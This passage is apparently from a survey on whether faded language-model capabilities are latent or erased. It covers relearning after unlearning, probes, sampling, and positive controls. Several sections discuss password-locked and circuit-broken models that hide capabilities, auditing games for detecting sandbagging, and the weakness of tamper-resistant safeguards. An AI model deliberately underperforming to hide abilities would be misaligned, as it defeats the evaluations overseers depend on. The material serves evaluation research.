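A simpler experiment shows how recovery spreads from one item to another. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b to memorise lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" occurred one or more times. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony". No passage contained "Mark". The table shows how often the pair came back:

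| Retraining | Pair had occurred once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| After 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| After 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

A never-exposed model given the same retraining never produced the pair, so the recovery data did not supply the link between the names, and the link must have survived the unlearning. The table also shows how the test can miss weaker links. The original model had memorised its lists exactly, even where the pair occurred only once, but in that case the pair did not return within 17 steps of retraining. The link may have been erased, or the retraining may not have reached it.

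Whether retraining restores the pair depends heavily on the text used. In a comparison using the same names, English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time. A list of women's names restored it in 20% of cases, Japanese text ending in "Anthony" in 9%, and gibberish also in 9%.

An unlearned model scored 24.7%, about chance, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity. Retraining on generally relevant text raised the score to 47.8% in English and 43.8% in German, while retraining on gibberish left it at 25.1%. This is weaker evidence of latency than the name experiment. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove direct answers from the text, but general knowledge of a subject can still help a model rule out wrong options. They ran never-exposed controls for the invented authors, the names and the memorised Harry Potter passages, but not for this test.

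#### The same topic or the same form

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that recovery depends mainly on the form of the recovery data, not its topic. They re-examined a benchmark on which more relevant text had produced more recovery. Each dataset had been used for one training pass, so larger datasets also got more updates. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of updates and compared the best result from each run, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, Latin filler text produced about as much recovery as text about the novels.

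The filler result may be weak evidence about the model's knowledge, because the score measured the overlap between its wording and the original model's answers. An unlearned model may produce garbled text, and retraining could raise the overlap by making its sentences more normal, without restoring any facts.

Their own experiment with TOFU avoids this problem by requiring an author's exact full name. They unlearned ten authors, then described each one by details such as place and date of birth and asked for the name. One question asked for the author born in Kuwait City on a certain day in 1956. One recovery set contained other questions about the same authors, and the other contained the same kind of question about different authors.

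The second set consistently restored more names, which is surprising because its text was about entirely different people, while the first set contained the answers. For example, one question in the first set asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer is Kuwait City. This would usually count as leakage. In one comparison, training on the first set recovered none of the names even after many updates, while training on the second recovered names after only a few.

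Yoon and colleagues found that the difference arose because unlearning had made stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" much less likely but had affected the names themselves less. Retraining on other authors restored the phrases, and the names came back with them. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, the unlearning had to suppress the names directly, and after 50 unlearning steps retraining no longer restored them.

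The retraining set T should resemble the test set V in form, so that researchers have a fair chance of recovering a latent capability. If they retrain on a different kind of text and nothing comes back, they may only have failed to restore the phrasing. But similar questions also make shortcuts easier to learn, so the more closely T matches V, the more important it is to run the same test on a model that was never exposed to the original material.

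These experiments all involve deliberate unlearning, which trains the model directly against particular sentences. Ordinary training on new material may not suppress stock phrases in the same way. But the birthday experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that it can suppress the format of an answer. When it does, practice with the old format could have much the same effect.

### Skills that cannot be split

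A skill such as coding has no obvious equivalent of T and V. Training on one solved programming problem can teach a model something about loops or recursion that it needs for another, even if the two problems look very different. Deeb and Roger therefore say that their method does not cover such capabilities, and they removed skill-testing questions from their version of WMDP.

Some skills depend on facts that researchers could split into one set for retraining and another for testing. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* gives the example of Python, which requires knowing the language's syntax and certain patterns for writing recursive functions. If a model could no longer use a particular programming library, researchers could retrain it on half of the library's functions and ask for the names and arguments of the rest. Function names often follow patterns, so researchers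 would also have to test a model that was never exposed to the library, to see how many names a good programmer could guess.

A model's recall of facts may not be a reliable guide to whether it has the skill. A reader commented on the post that, in current interpretability thinking, networks may use different kinds of circuits to memorise random facts and to carry out skills. A model could then remember the names of functions but lose the ability to combine them into a program, or the reverse.

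Another partial substitute is to retrain the model on something outside the skill. When Greenblatt and colleagues hid a model's coding and mathematical abilities behind a password, training on either restored the other. If both abilities had faded during the same stage of ordinary training, and training on mathematics restored coding, that would be good evidence that the coding ability was latent. The test works only if the same thing is suppressing both abilities. Training on mathematics may also improve coding in a model that never learned to code well, so this test needs a never-exposed model for comparison too.

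Researchers can also accept that T will teach the model something about V, and subtract what it teaches. Let $G$ be the rise in accuracy on V after training on T. The part that leakage doesn't explain is

$$G_{\text{faded}} - G_{\text{never-exposed}}.$$

If the faded model rises from 10% to 60% on new programming problems and a never-exposed model rises from 10% to 45%, the faded model's gain is 15 percentage points larger. A researcher who tested only the faded model would have attributed its full 50-point gain to latent ability. But the 15-point difference depends on how well the two models match in general learning ability, which is the problem the split was meant to avoid.

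A developer could avoid some of this by planting material before the training stage being studied. For example, the developer could include in the training data an invented programming language with 40 commands, whose names and effects are assigned at random. If the model later stopped being able to write programs in it, researchers could retrain it on programs that use 20 of the commands and test it on the other 20. The model couldn't work out the missing commands from the retrained ones, so it would have to remember what they do to use them correctly. It would also have to fit them into working programs, which is closer to a real skill than reciting birthdays, although the retraining could have taught it that part.

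## Evidence from prompts, repeated sampling and internal measurements

Researchers can also look for a faded capability without recovery training, by rewording the request, asking the same question many times, or examining the model's activations (the numbers its units produce as it processes a text). None of these methods changes the model's weights, so a correct answer can't be the result of new training. But it could still have come from the prompt, from luck, or from a classifier that learned the answer while being trained to read the activations, so researchers need a separate control for each possibility.

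### Prompts that bring a capability back

Success on a reworded request that contains no part of a solution is the strongest evidence that a faded capability is latent. If a model fails when told to name a country's capital but succeeds when the same request appears as a quiz question, the name must have come from the weights.

In 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning often causes losses of this kind. On their account, a model infers from the prompt which task to do, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the newly trained tasks. They proposed that the older abilities remain and that a different prompt can bring them back. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) note that this hypothesis had been validated on synthetic data and small transformers. They tested a similar idea on larger models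 that had learned language tasks one after another.

Each model received the opening part of a correct explanation and completed it. On two tasks of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama2-13B needed the first 40% of the explanation to return steadily to its earlier performance, Llama2-7B needed 50%, Mistral-7B 60% and Qwen2-0.5B 80%. But in the same study's check, only the first 20% was free of information that helped with the answer. With that much of the explanation, the 7B and 13B models recovered only partly.

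Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the longer openings may have supplied the reasoning instead of reviving it. Testing a never-exposed model with the same openings would show how much of the reasoning they supply. In a second test, searching for meaningless suffixes separately for each question restored over 90% of the lost answers. However, suffixes optimised in this way may themselves carry information about the answer.

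*Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, and its score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, fell from 65% to 44%. They examined 300 quiz questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned one had not. In 77.3% of cases, the fault was the answer's format or length. A prompt with four worked examples recovered correct answers to 90% of the 300.

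Four examples can hardly supply the answers to hundreds of unrelated quiz questions, so most of those facts were probably latent. Nobody was trying to remove them, so the result is directly relevant to ordinary fading, but the training was fairly gentle because it changed only a LoRA add-on. The choice of questions may also exaggerate the prompt's effect, since any new wording would probably turn some borderline failures into successes. Trying the same prompt on questions that both models had failed would show how often that happens.

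The scoring rule also made a large difference. After the same medical training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's quiz score fell from 31% to 1% when answers had to match exactly, and from 39 to 14 when overlapping words earned credit. Its accuracy on non-medical multiple-choice questions rose slightly.

#### When the prompt can teach

Worked examples are riskier when the capability is a skill. Four solved problems in an unfamiliar notation may teach a competent model the notation without changing its weights.

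A never-exposed model should get exactly the same prompt, and only the faded model's extra improvement counts as evidence that the capability is latent. Researchers who try many wordings should choose the best one using questions separate from those in the final test, because the best of 20 wordings will look good partly by chance.

Some prompts deliberately give part of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplied the first token of answers that models had failed to recall. It split the failures by whether the model could get the answer right at least once in 16 tries when allowed to reason first, which it took as a sign that the fact was stored. The cue recovered the following shares:

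| Model | Some sign that the fact was stored | No such sign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 61.0% | 33.8% |

The second group may include stored facts that the model failed to produce in 16 tries, as well as answers that are easy to complete once the model is given the first token. A recovery rate of 30% with this cue would be weak evidence of latency, while 60% would be more persuasive if a model never exposed to the facts did much worse.

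Another control is to take the helpful material from a different item. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) did this with activations. It restored the retrieval of facts in Pythia-410M, a small language model, by replacing one internal state while the model processed the request. Accuracy was 96.3% with a state from a question about the same fact, 95.1% with a state from a different fact, and 94.6% and 92.8% with states from questions about currencies and populations. A state from another fact could not have contained the answer, so the answer must have come from the model's weights. The same control can be applied to prompts by taking the examples or hints from unrelated items.

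### Repeated sampling and lucky guesses

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. A model that normally answers wrongly may be right once in 50 tries. If each try has a probability $p$ of being right by luck, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one lucky success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

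The table's middle row is for a guess that is equally likely to be any of the 18,961 concepts in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms, each with its own identifier.

| Tries | 1 | 5 | 16 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 76% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 18,961 identifiers, all equally likely | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.26% |
| An answer the model gives to 2% of all such questions | 2% | 10% | 28% | 64% |

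One correct answer in 50 samples is fairly strong evidence when the answer is an arbitrary identifier, but it is no evidence on a four-option question. For multiple choice, the share of correct answers is more informative, but only across many questions. Researchers should also shuffle the options, because a model that always picks the first one will be right all 50 times on some questions and never on others.

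The last row concerns open-ended questions, where an answer that a model gives often, whatever the question, will sometimes be right by chance. Researchers can measure this by scoring the samples for each question against the answer to a different question. If "1948" appears as often for other organisations as for the one founded in 1948, its appearance is not evidence that the model knows when that organisation was founded.

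For skills, the chance level depends on what counts as success. A program that passes a thorough set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, whereas a guessed yes/no answer to a long mathematics problem is right half the time. A competent model may also work out a solution it never learned, and is more likely to do so with more tries. Comparing it with a never-exposed model given the same number of tries controls for both luck and general competence.

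#### Testing whether sampled facts are learned faster

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, checked whether sampling finds anything that matters for later training. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the identifiers of 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology. The model got 22 right when it took the most probable token at every step. They also sampled 50 answers per term and counted a fact as latent if at least one was correct. They then trained the model on all 800 term-identifier pairs for 20 epochs.

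The model learned the latent facts after an average of 2.9 epochs and the others after 11.4. Latent facts for which at least 10% of the samples were correct took 1.0 epoch, against 3.4 for the other latent facts. Terms that are common in medical writing might be easier to learn for other reasons, so the analysis adjusted for how often terms and identifiers appeared in the literature. After this adjustment, an unlearned latent fact was still about 2.7 times as likely to be learned at any given point as an unlearned fact that wasn't latent (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 3.73). This ratio is an average, because the advantage changed during training.

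A second experiment used the Gene Ontology, which catalogues the functions of genes. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong and that were not in the training set. The model got only 22 of the 379 right at any point. Latent facts were far more likely than other facts to be among those 22, with a ratio of 13.7, though the interval was wide, from 4.4 to 42.6.

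Sampling had identified 40 of these withheld terms as latent. Guessing uniformly at random among the ontology's 39,354 terms would have produced about 0.5 successes on average, so chance cannot explain this result. Some of the 40 might be terms that the model outputs often regardless of the prompt.

The training gains are harder to interpret. The model already assigns a latent fact a noticeable probability, which alone could explain the faster learning. A withheld fact also counted as recovered if the model answered it correctly after any of the 20 epochs, which gave borderline facts many chances to count. Of 43 gene terms that the model had answered correctly before training, 24 became wrong at some point, so borderline answers evidently changed from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong.

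These facts had also probably never been well learned, whereas a faded capability once worked. The experiment therefore shows that sampling can detect weakly stored facts, but not how well it detects faded ones. Sampling can easily miss a faded fact. If the right answer has a probability of 1%, 50 samples include it only 39% of the time, and at 0.1%, only 5%. For a short known answer, computing its probability directly takes less compute and is more precise than sampling.

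#### How many tries should count

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's *accessible support* as the behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. The definition needs these limits because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so "can produce" is meaningless without them. They call training elicitation when it makes behaviours in the accessible support more likely, and creation when it brings new behaviours within reach.

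One framework describes a model's possible behaviours as a landscape. Behaviours in a "basin" appear under ordinary sampling, while those in a "tail" appear only with many tries. Behaviours behind a "barrier" require a chain of unlikely steps, and some others are out of reach altogether. The main evidence that a behaviour was in the tail is that the model produces it before training when given more tries.

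The argument draws on a standard result for training that rewards good answers and penalises departures from the starting model. For two answers $a$ and $b$, with starting probabilities $p_0$ and rewards $R$, the ideal trained model has probabilities $q$ that satisfy

$$\ln\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \ln\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the right answer starts out 900 times less likely than a wrong one. It overtakes the wrong one when the last term exceeds ln 900, or about 6.8. A test that looks only at the top answer would record a sudden jump, although the model had merely reweighted answers it could already give.

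The definition of accessible support is useful for studying a faded capability, but it does not match latency exactly. A model may have stored every step of a solution and still never produce it in a practical number of tries. A solution with 20 steps, each with a probability of one half, appears about once in a million tries. A never-exposed model may also reach an answer through general competence, and the answer would then count as accessible without being a remnant of earlier learning. Li and Liu call accessible support a diagnostic concept and offer no unique way to estimate it. Researchers therefore have to state the number of tries and give a never-exposed model the same number.

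### Probes that learn the task themselves

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. If a probe can read the right answer from a model that no longer gives it, the model may still contain that information. Training the probe doesn't change the model's weights, but the probe has its own weights and could learn the task from its training data.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes had to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They call the difference *selectivity*:

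$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have scored higher on the first layer only because it makes words easier to tell apart.

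Later work disputes how much control tasks reveal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word only one label, so the best solution is pure memorisation, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting scored 74.5% on random labels and so looked unselective, although another test in the same paper had found it the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to encode the labels using the probe, and argues that this avoids having to tune the probe for selectivity.

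A control should also target the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states, copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning, would help it recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random helpful state above a random unhelpful one. The average difference was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so the real probes had detected more than position.

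Even a selective probe doesn't show that the information comes from the faded capability. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) trained an image classifier on a series of tasks, and the classifier's accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. A new linear output layer, trained on the first task's data with the rest of the network frozen, reached 41.5%. A linear classifier reading only the network's first block reached 66.9%, which is higher than the original accuracy.

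The paper concludes that the early visual representations survived and became even better suited to the first task. That may be true, but a figure above 100% cannot be the share of a capability that the network kept. Later tasks may have taught the network general visual features that the new output layer then used to learn the first task. The decisive comparison is with a network trained only on the later tasks and given a new output layer trained in the same way. If that network also reaches 41.5%, the result doesn't show whether the original network remembered the first task.

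Arbitrary facts allow a stricter test here too. Researchers could train a probe to read the birth years of invented people from a model's activations, using half of the people for training and the other half for testing. Success would mean the activations contained the missing birth years, unless a probe on a model never exposed to those facts did as well by using clues in the names.

### Comparing activations with a retrained model

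Researchers can compare activations directly instead of training a probe. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) took an image classifier trained on 1,000 categories and applied several unlearning methods to 100 of them. They compared the resulting models with the original and with a model retrained without those categories. Their measure, *centered kernel alignment*, calculates how similar a model's activations are for every pair of images, then compares these patterns of similarity between models. A value of 1 means the patterns match.

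Every unlearned model was more similar to the original model than to the retrained one, even when its accuracy closely matched the retrained model's. Applying the unlearning to only the final layer gave similar activations and accuracy in many cases. Kim and colleagues infer that these methods mostly change the final layer, which turns features into category labels, and leave the features largely intact. Three other methods produced activations that resembled neither model's, and plots of their features showed the categories scattered.

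Similarity to the original model is limited evidence of latency. The unlearned models started from the original's weights, while the retrained model started from scratch, and they also kept features for 900 categories. They might therefore resemble the original even if they had lost everything specific to the other 100. The same applies to a faded model, which comes directly from its pre-fade checkpoint.

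The distance between models that differ only in their seed would serve as a baseline, as in Zhou's experiment. A better-matched control would start from the weights the faded model had before the capability appeared, then go through the same later training. Researchers should also compare activations on inputs that require the capability, because an average over all inputs may mostly reflect features that nobody expected to change.

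### Internal signs of recovery

An internal measurement is more convincing if it predicts what happens in recovery training. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested this with 398 models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors. They used the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words an internal state would lead to if the model's later layers acted on it in their average way. For layer $\ell$, it uses the matrix

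$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state at that layer and $h_T$ the state at a later one. The matrix gives the average effect of a small change in the first on the second. Applying it to an internal state and converting the result into words gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary.

Song and colleagues asked questions that pointed to an author without giving the name, and kept only those where the model did not say any part of it. They called the name accessible if part of it ranked in the top ten at any of the layers and positions they examined. Looking in many places gives luck many chances, just as repeated sampling does, so they scaled the share of accessible names, $A$, against a model that had never seen those authors:

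$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never-exposed}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never-exposed}}}.$$

The median was 0.69, and 85% of the unlearned models were above the never-exposed level. Medians for individual methods ranged from 0 to 1.

They then retrained a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. The never-exposed model got the same retraining, and they subtracted its gains. Rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, show how well the earlier score predicted the outcome:

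| Comparison between models | Correlation with J-Access |
|---|---|
| Share of answers recovered | 0.35 |
| The same, within each unlearning method | 0.45 |
| The same, only models that passed a standard test of forgetting | 0.18 |
| Steps needed to recover | −0.70 |

Models with higher scores recovered faster and somewhat more fully. But the relation was weakest among models that had passed the standard test, the ones most like a model whose capability is no longer visible.

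The score predicted which individual answers would return about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.504 (chance is 0.5). The probability the model assigned to the right answer before retraining was only a slightly better predictor, at 0.582. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a retrieval pathway shared by many facts, and that retraining on a few reopens it for the rest. This resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning. If Song and colleagues' explanation is right, an internal score may measure how far the shared pathway is blocked without showing whether a particular fact is still stored.

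Song and colleagues also trained models to lower the score directly. With the strongest penalty, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers recovered rose from 28% to 39%, so the training had made the knowledge harder for the lens to detect. Ordinary training does not target the score, so a low score is less likely to reflect knowledge hidden from the lens. It is unknown whether the correlations hold for ordinary fading. A developer could test this by planting invented facts before a training stage, recording the score at several later checkpoints, and then running recovery training from each.

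## When recovery is slow or fails

Nobody has a reliable way to show that a model has lost a capability for good. Taylor and colleagues ran into this problem in their auditing game, where no ordinary model was allowed to score more than five percentage points below the model it came from. Fine-tuning lowered two ordinary models' scores on a computer security test by about ten points. The researchers left that test out for both models because they could not rule out that the models still had the ability and merely failed to use it in some circumstances. They add that the five-point rule would be unnecessary if someone could verify a genuine loss.

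A failed recovery is evidence of erasure only to the extent that the same procedure would have found a latent capability. Researchers can check this with a *positive control*, a model known to hold a hidden capability. The procedure's *miss rate* is the share of positive controls in which it finds nothing. Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should count:

$$\frac{P(\text{latent} \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{erased} \mid \text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{latent})}{P(\text{erased})} \times \frac{m}{1-f}$$

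Here $m$ is the miss rate, and $f$ is the share of models without the capability in which the test wrongly detects it. Suppose the capability is equally likely to be latent or absent before the test, and $f$ is zero. If the test misses 5% of latent capabilities, a failure to detect the capability lowers the probability that it is latent from 50% to about 5%. The probability falls only to 33% if the test misses half of them, and stays at 50% if it misses them all.

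A perfect record on a few positive controls leaves a lot of room for misses. When a test succeeds on all $N$ controls, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/N}$:

| Positive controls, all detected | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 78% | 45% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| Probability of latency after a failure, at that rate | 44% | 31% | 21% | 12% | 5% |

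In the final round of the auditing game, one demonstration was enough to unlock every locked model, but there were only two, so the round belongs in the first column. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. The limits also hold only if the controls resemble the model under test, but a password-locked capability is probably easier to recover than one that faded long ago.

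The miss rate also depends on how people carry out the test. The auditors ran out of time to train any model on the computer security task, and at the end of the game they gave one of the two locked models a 49% chance of being locked. Training on one demonstration unlocked that model after the game, so the audit missed a hidden ability that the method could have detected.

Positive controls should therefore go through the same procedure as the faded model, with the same time limit and without inside knowledge. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) follows this principle with a method that compares a model's internal activity when it underperforms and when it does not. Supplying the password would make that comparison easy, but a tester who knew the password would not need the method. The researchers instead write the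 beginning of the model's answer, which recovers part of the hidden capability.

### The Elicitation Game

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used positive controls to compare several elicitation methods. They password-locked all the models that served as controls and also applied circuit breaking to some, which changed those models' internal representations as well as their answers when the password was missing. They expected circuit breaking to make the hidden capability harder to elicit.

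Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and *steering*, which changes a model's activations while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the capability in both password-locked and circuit-broken models, but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining methods seemed to help, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

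Prompting worked well on multiple-choice questions with both kinds of model, but it did not reveal the hidden coding ability of the circuit-broken ones. Testing it only on multiple-choice questions would have missed this failure, so a positive control needs to match the faded capability in the type of task as well as in how later training may have hidden it.

The result for steering has not held up so well. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) steered in a different way. It chose a direction $v$ in the activations $h$ and replaced the model's value along that direction with a reference value $t^\star$ taken from data:

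$$h \mapsto h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^\star v.$$

On multiple choice, this method did as well as fine-tuning for eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also brought out hidden coding ability in three models specialised for code. These models were password-locked, so the result doesn't settle whether the method can overcome circuit breaking. But it shows that a miss may be due to the version of a method used, and that one version's miss rate is weak evidence about the next version's.

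### Why a stored capability may not come back

The learning rate alone can determine the outcome of retraining. *Distance Is Not Enough* retrained a small Llama model that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors. The retraining was one pass through a mixture of forgotten and retained material. The paper measured *extraction strength*, roughly the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word once given the beginning. Before retraining, the unlearned model scored 0.035 and the model never exposed to those authors scored 0.060.

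| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 0.047 | 0.461 | 0.611 | 0.358 | 0.134 |
| Never-exposed model | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.103 | 0.135 | 0.109 |
| Unlearned model's general ability | 0.584 | 0.587 | 0.592 | 0.550 | 0.445 |

At the lowest learning rate, the unlearned model scored below the never-exposed one, and at the highest it scored barely above it. A researcher who had tried only those two rates could easily have concluded that the material was gone. At 0.00002, the unlearned model scored about six times as high as the never-exposed one. The highest rate failed because it damaged the whole model, as the fall in general ability shows. Replacing AdamW with the Adagrad optimiser at the highest rate gave a score of 0.597 and left general ability intact.

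*Distance Is Not Enough* sensibly treats a setting as uninformative if no unlearned model's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10 under it. The unlearned models thus act as positive controls for one another. A researcher with only one faded model lacks these controls, and needs a separate model with a known hidden capability to tell a weak setting from a real loss.

Recovery was also sensitive to the learning rate in other experiments. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports almost no recovery at a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate in its main experiments. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), the learning rates that worked best with harmless recovery data were about a tenth of those that worked with harmful data. The search over learning rates therefore has to be repeated whenever the recovery data change.

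The mixture of data may matter too. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, the unlearned model scored 0.038 after one pass through the forgotten material alone, 0.039 after one pass through the retained material alone, and 0.461 after one pass through both. But the combined set was ten times as large as the forgotten material, so the extra updates, rather than the mixing, may have caused the improvement.

Poor demonstrations can hold a model below its hidden ability, as Llama-7B's demonstrations did in the password experiments. Taylor and colleagues warn that a reasoning model often has its own way of working through a problem, which training on another model's solutions could disrupt, even if those solutions are good. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no good demonstrations. Reinforcement learning is an alternative if someone can grade the answers, but Greenblatt and colleagues found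 it somewhat less reliable. It also needs the model to produce a good answer occasionally, and a model whose capability is strongly suppressed may never do so.

Recovery data can also fail because they are too unlike the test. Earlier studies brought out locked capabilities by training models to stop refusing requests. When Taylor and colleagues tried this, refusals almost disappeared, but no locked model improved and scores on most tests fell. They point out that the earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests.

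Suppression can also differ from one item or task to the next. One of the two locked models in the auditing game underperformed on many tasks, and a single science demonstration raised its score by 17 points on the computer security test and 41 points at noughts and crosses. The other underperformed only on computer security. Training it on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its security score. Failure to recover a skill by training on a different one therefore does not show whether the model still stores that skill.

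### Training a model to relearn slowly

Unlearning researchers want forgotten material to be hard to bring back, so some of them now train for slow relearning directly. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up a model's excess error over the course of retraining:

$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \left(E_t - E^*\right)$$

where $E_t$ is the error on the forgotten data after $t$ steps and $E^*$ the error of a model fully trained on them. A longer delay means slower relearning, though a worse starting point lengthens it too.

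For gradient descent on a simple, bowl-shaped loss, they show that the delay is at most

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\left(L_0 - L^*\right).$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss at the start of retraining, $L^*$ is the lowest loss the model can reach, and the $\lambda$s are the curvatures of the loss in its steepest and flattest directions. An unlearning method can raise this limit without removing any information, either by making the model start retraining at a higher loss or by making the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent.

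Tran and Woo aim for both. Their method raises the loss on the forgotten data and mixes a little random noise into the weights at every step. The noise may well erase something, but we can't tell how much from a long delay in relearning. They also try to maximise that delay. A better target would be the time a model that never saw the data takes to learn it, because if a model takes longer than that, something is obstructing its learning.

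When they retrained image classifiers by gradient descent, their method combined long delays with accuracy close to that of a model retrained without the data. The ranking of methods stayed much the same across three step sizes. But when they used the Adam optimiser on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, adding both parts of their method to an existing one shortened the delay from 530 to 507, even though it halved the nudity score from 0.50 to 0.25. They attribute the shorter delay to the way Adam works. The difference in delay is under 5% and they give no error bars, so it may be partly chance, but the model that had apparently forgotten more was still no slower to relearn.

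*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates how fast a model trains from what it contains more completely. Its method, SpecDef, rescales some of the model's weights and adds layers that cancel the change. This leaves the model's outputs practically unchanged but makes its loss so steep that training at ordinary learning rates breaks the model.

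The test of SpecDef used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned dangerous biology. Without SpecDef, the model got back above 60% on a biology test in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With strong rescaling, training broke the model within about 13 steps at every learning rate tested. The rescaling had removed nothing, so the failure to relearn was not evidence that the knowledge was gone. Milder rescaling could make training faster with some optimisers. Two models can therefore store the same knowledge and relearn it at very different speeds.

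A faded model is unlikely to resist relearning this strongly, but it may have lost plasticity, which would also slow relearning, though less. Teaching the model an unrelated task should reveal either problem, because SpecDef slows all learning, not just learning of one subject. That check would miss a method that slowed relearning only of the forgotten material.

### How far a wider search helps

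A capability that recovers slowly under one training set-up often recovers faster under another. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model to withstand fine-tuning, and tested it against up to 26 set-ups. Resistance varied when fine-tuning used learning rates outside the range TAR had trained against, or updated only a small number of parameters.

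Rosati and colleagues later tested TAR at several learning rates. At the lowest rate, the model scored only 31% on dangerous biology after 510 steps. At a rate ten times higher, it passed 60% after about 66 steps. They also compared ten earlier defences for unlearned models and found that none withstood standard fine-tuning once they varied the learning rate. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of such defences often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but in tests by other researchers the best resisted several hundred.

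This is a good reason to distrust slow relearning after a narrow search, but a wider search also makes it easier to teach a model something new. Rosati and colleagues tested a model from O'Brien and colleagues that had been trained on heavily filtered data. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it reached only 48% after 510 steps. At 0.00003, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, compared with about 66 for TAR and 20 to 50 for several other unlearned models. The comparison is rough because the filtered model came from a different model family. But a researcher who kept searching until the score recovered would have concluded that the knowledge was latent in a model that had seen very little of it. Longer training has the same effect. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, ten passes through the mixed data took the never-exposed model from 0.060 to 0.365.

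Giving the never-exposed model the same search over settings guards against this mistake. The test is whether any reasonable setting separates the two models, not whether one restores the faded model's score.

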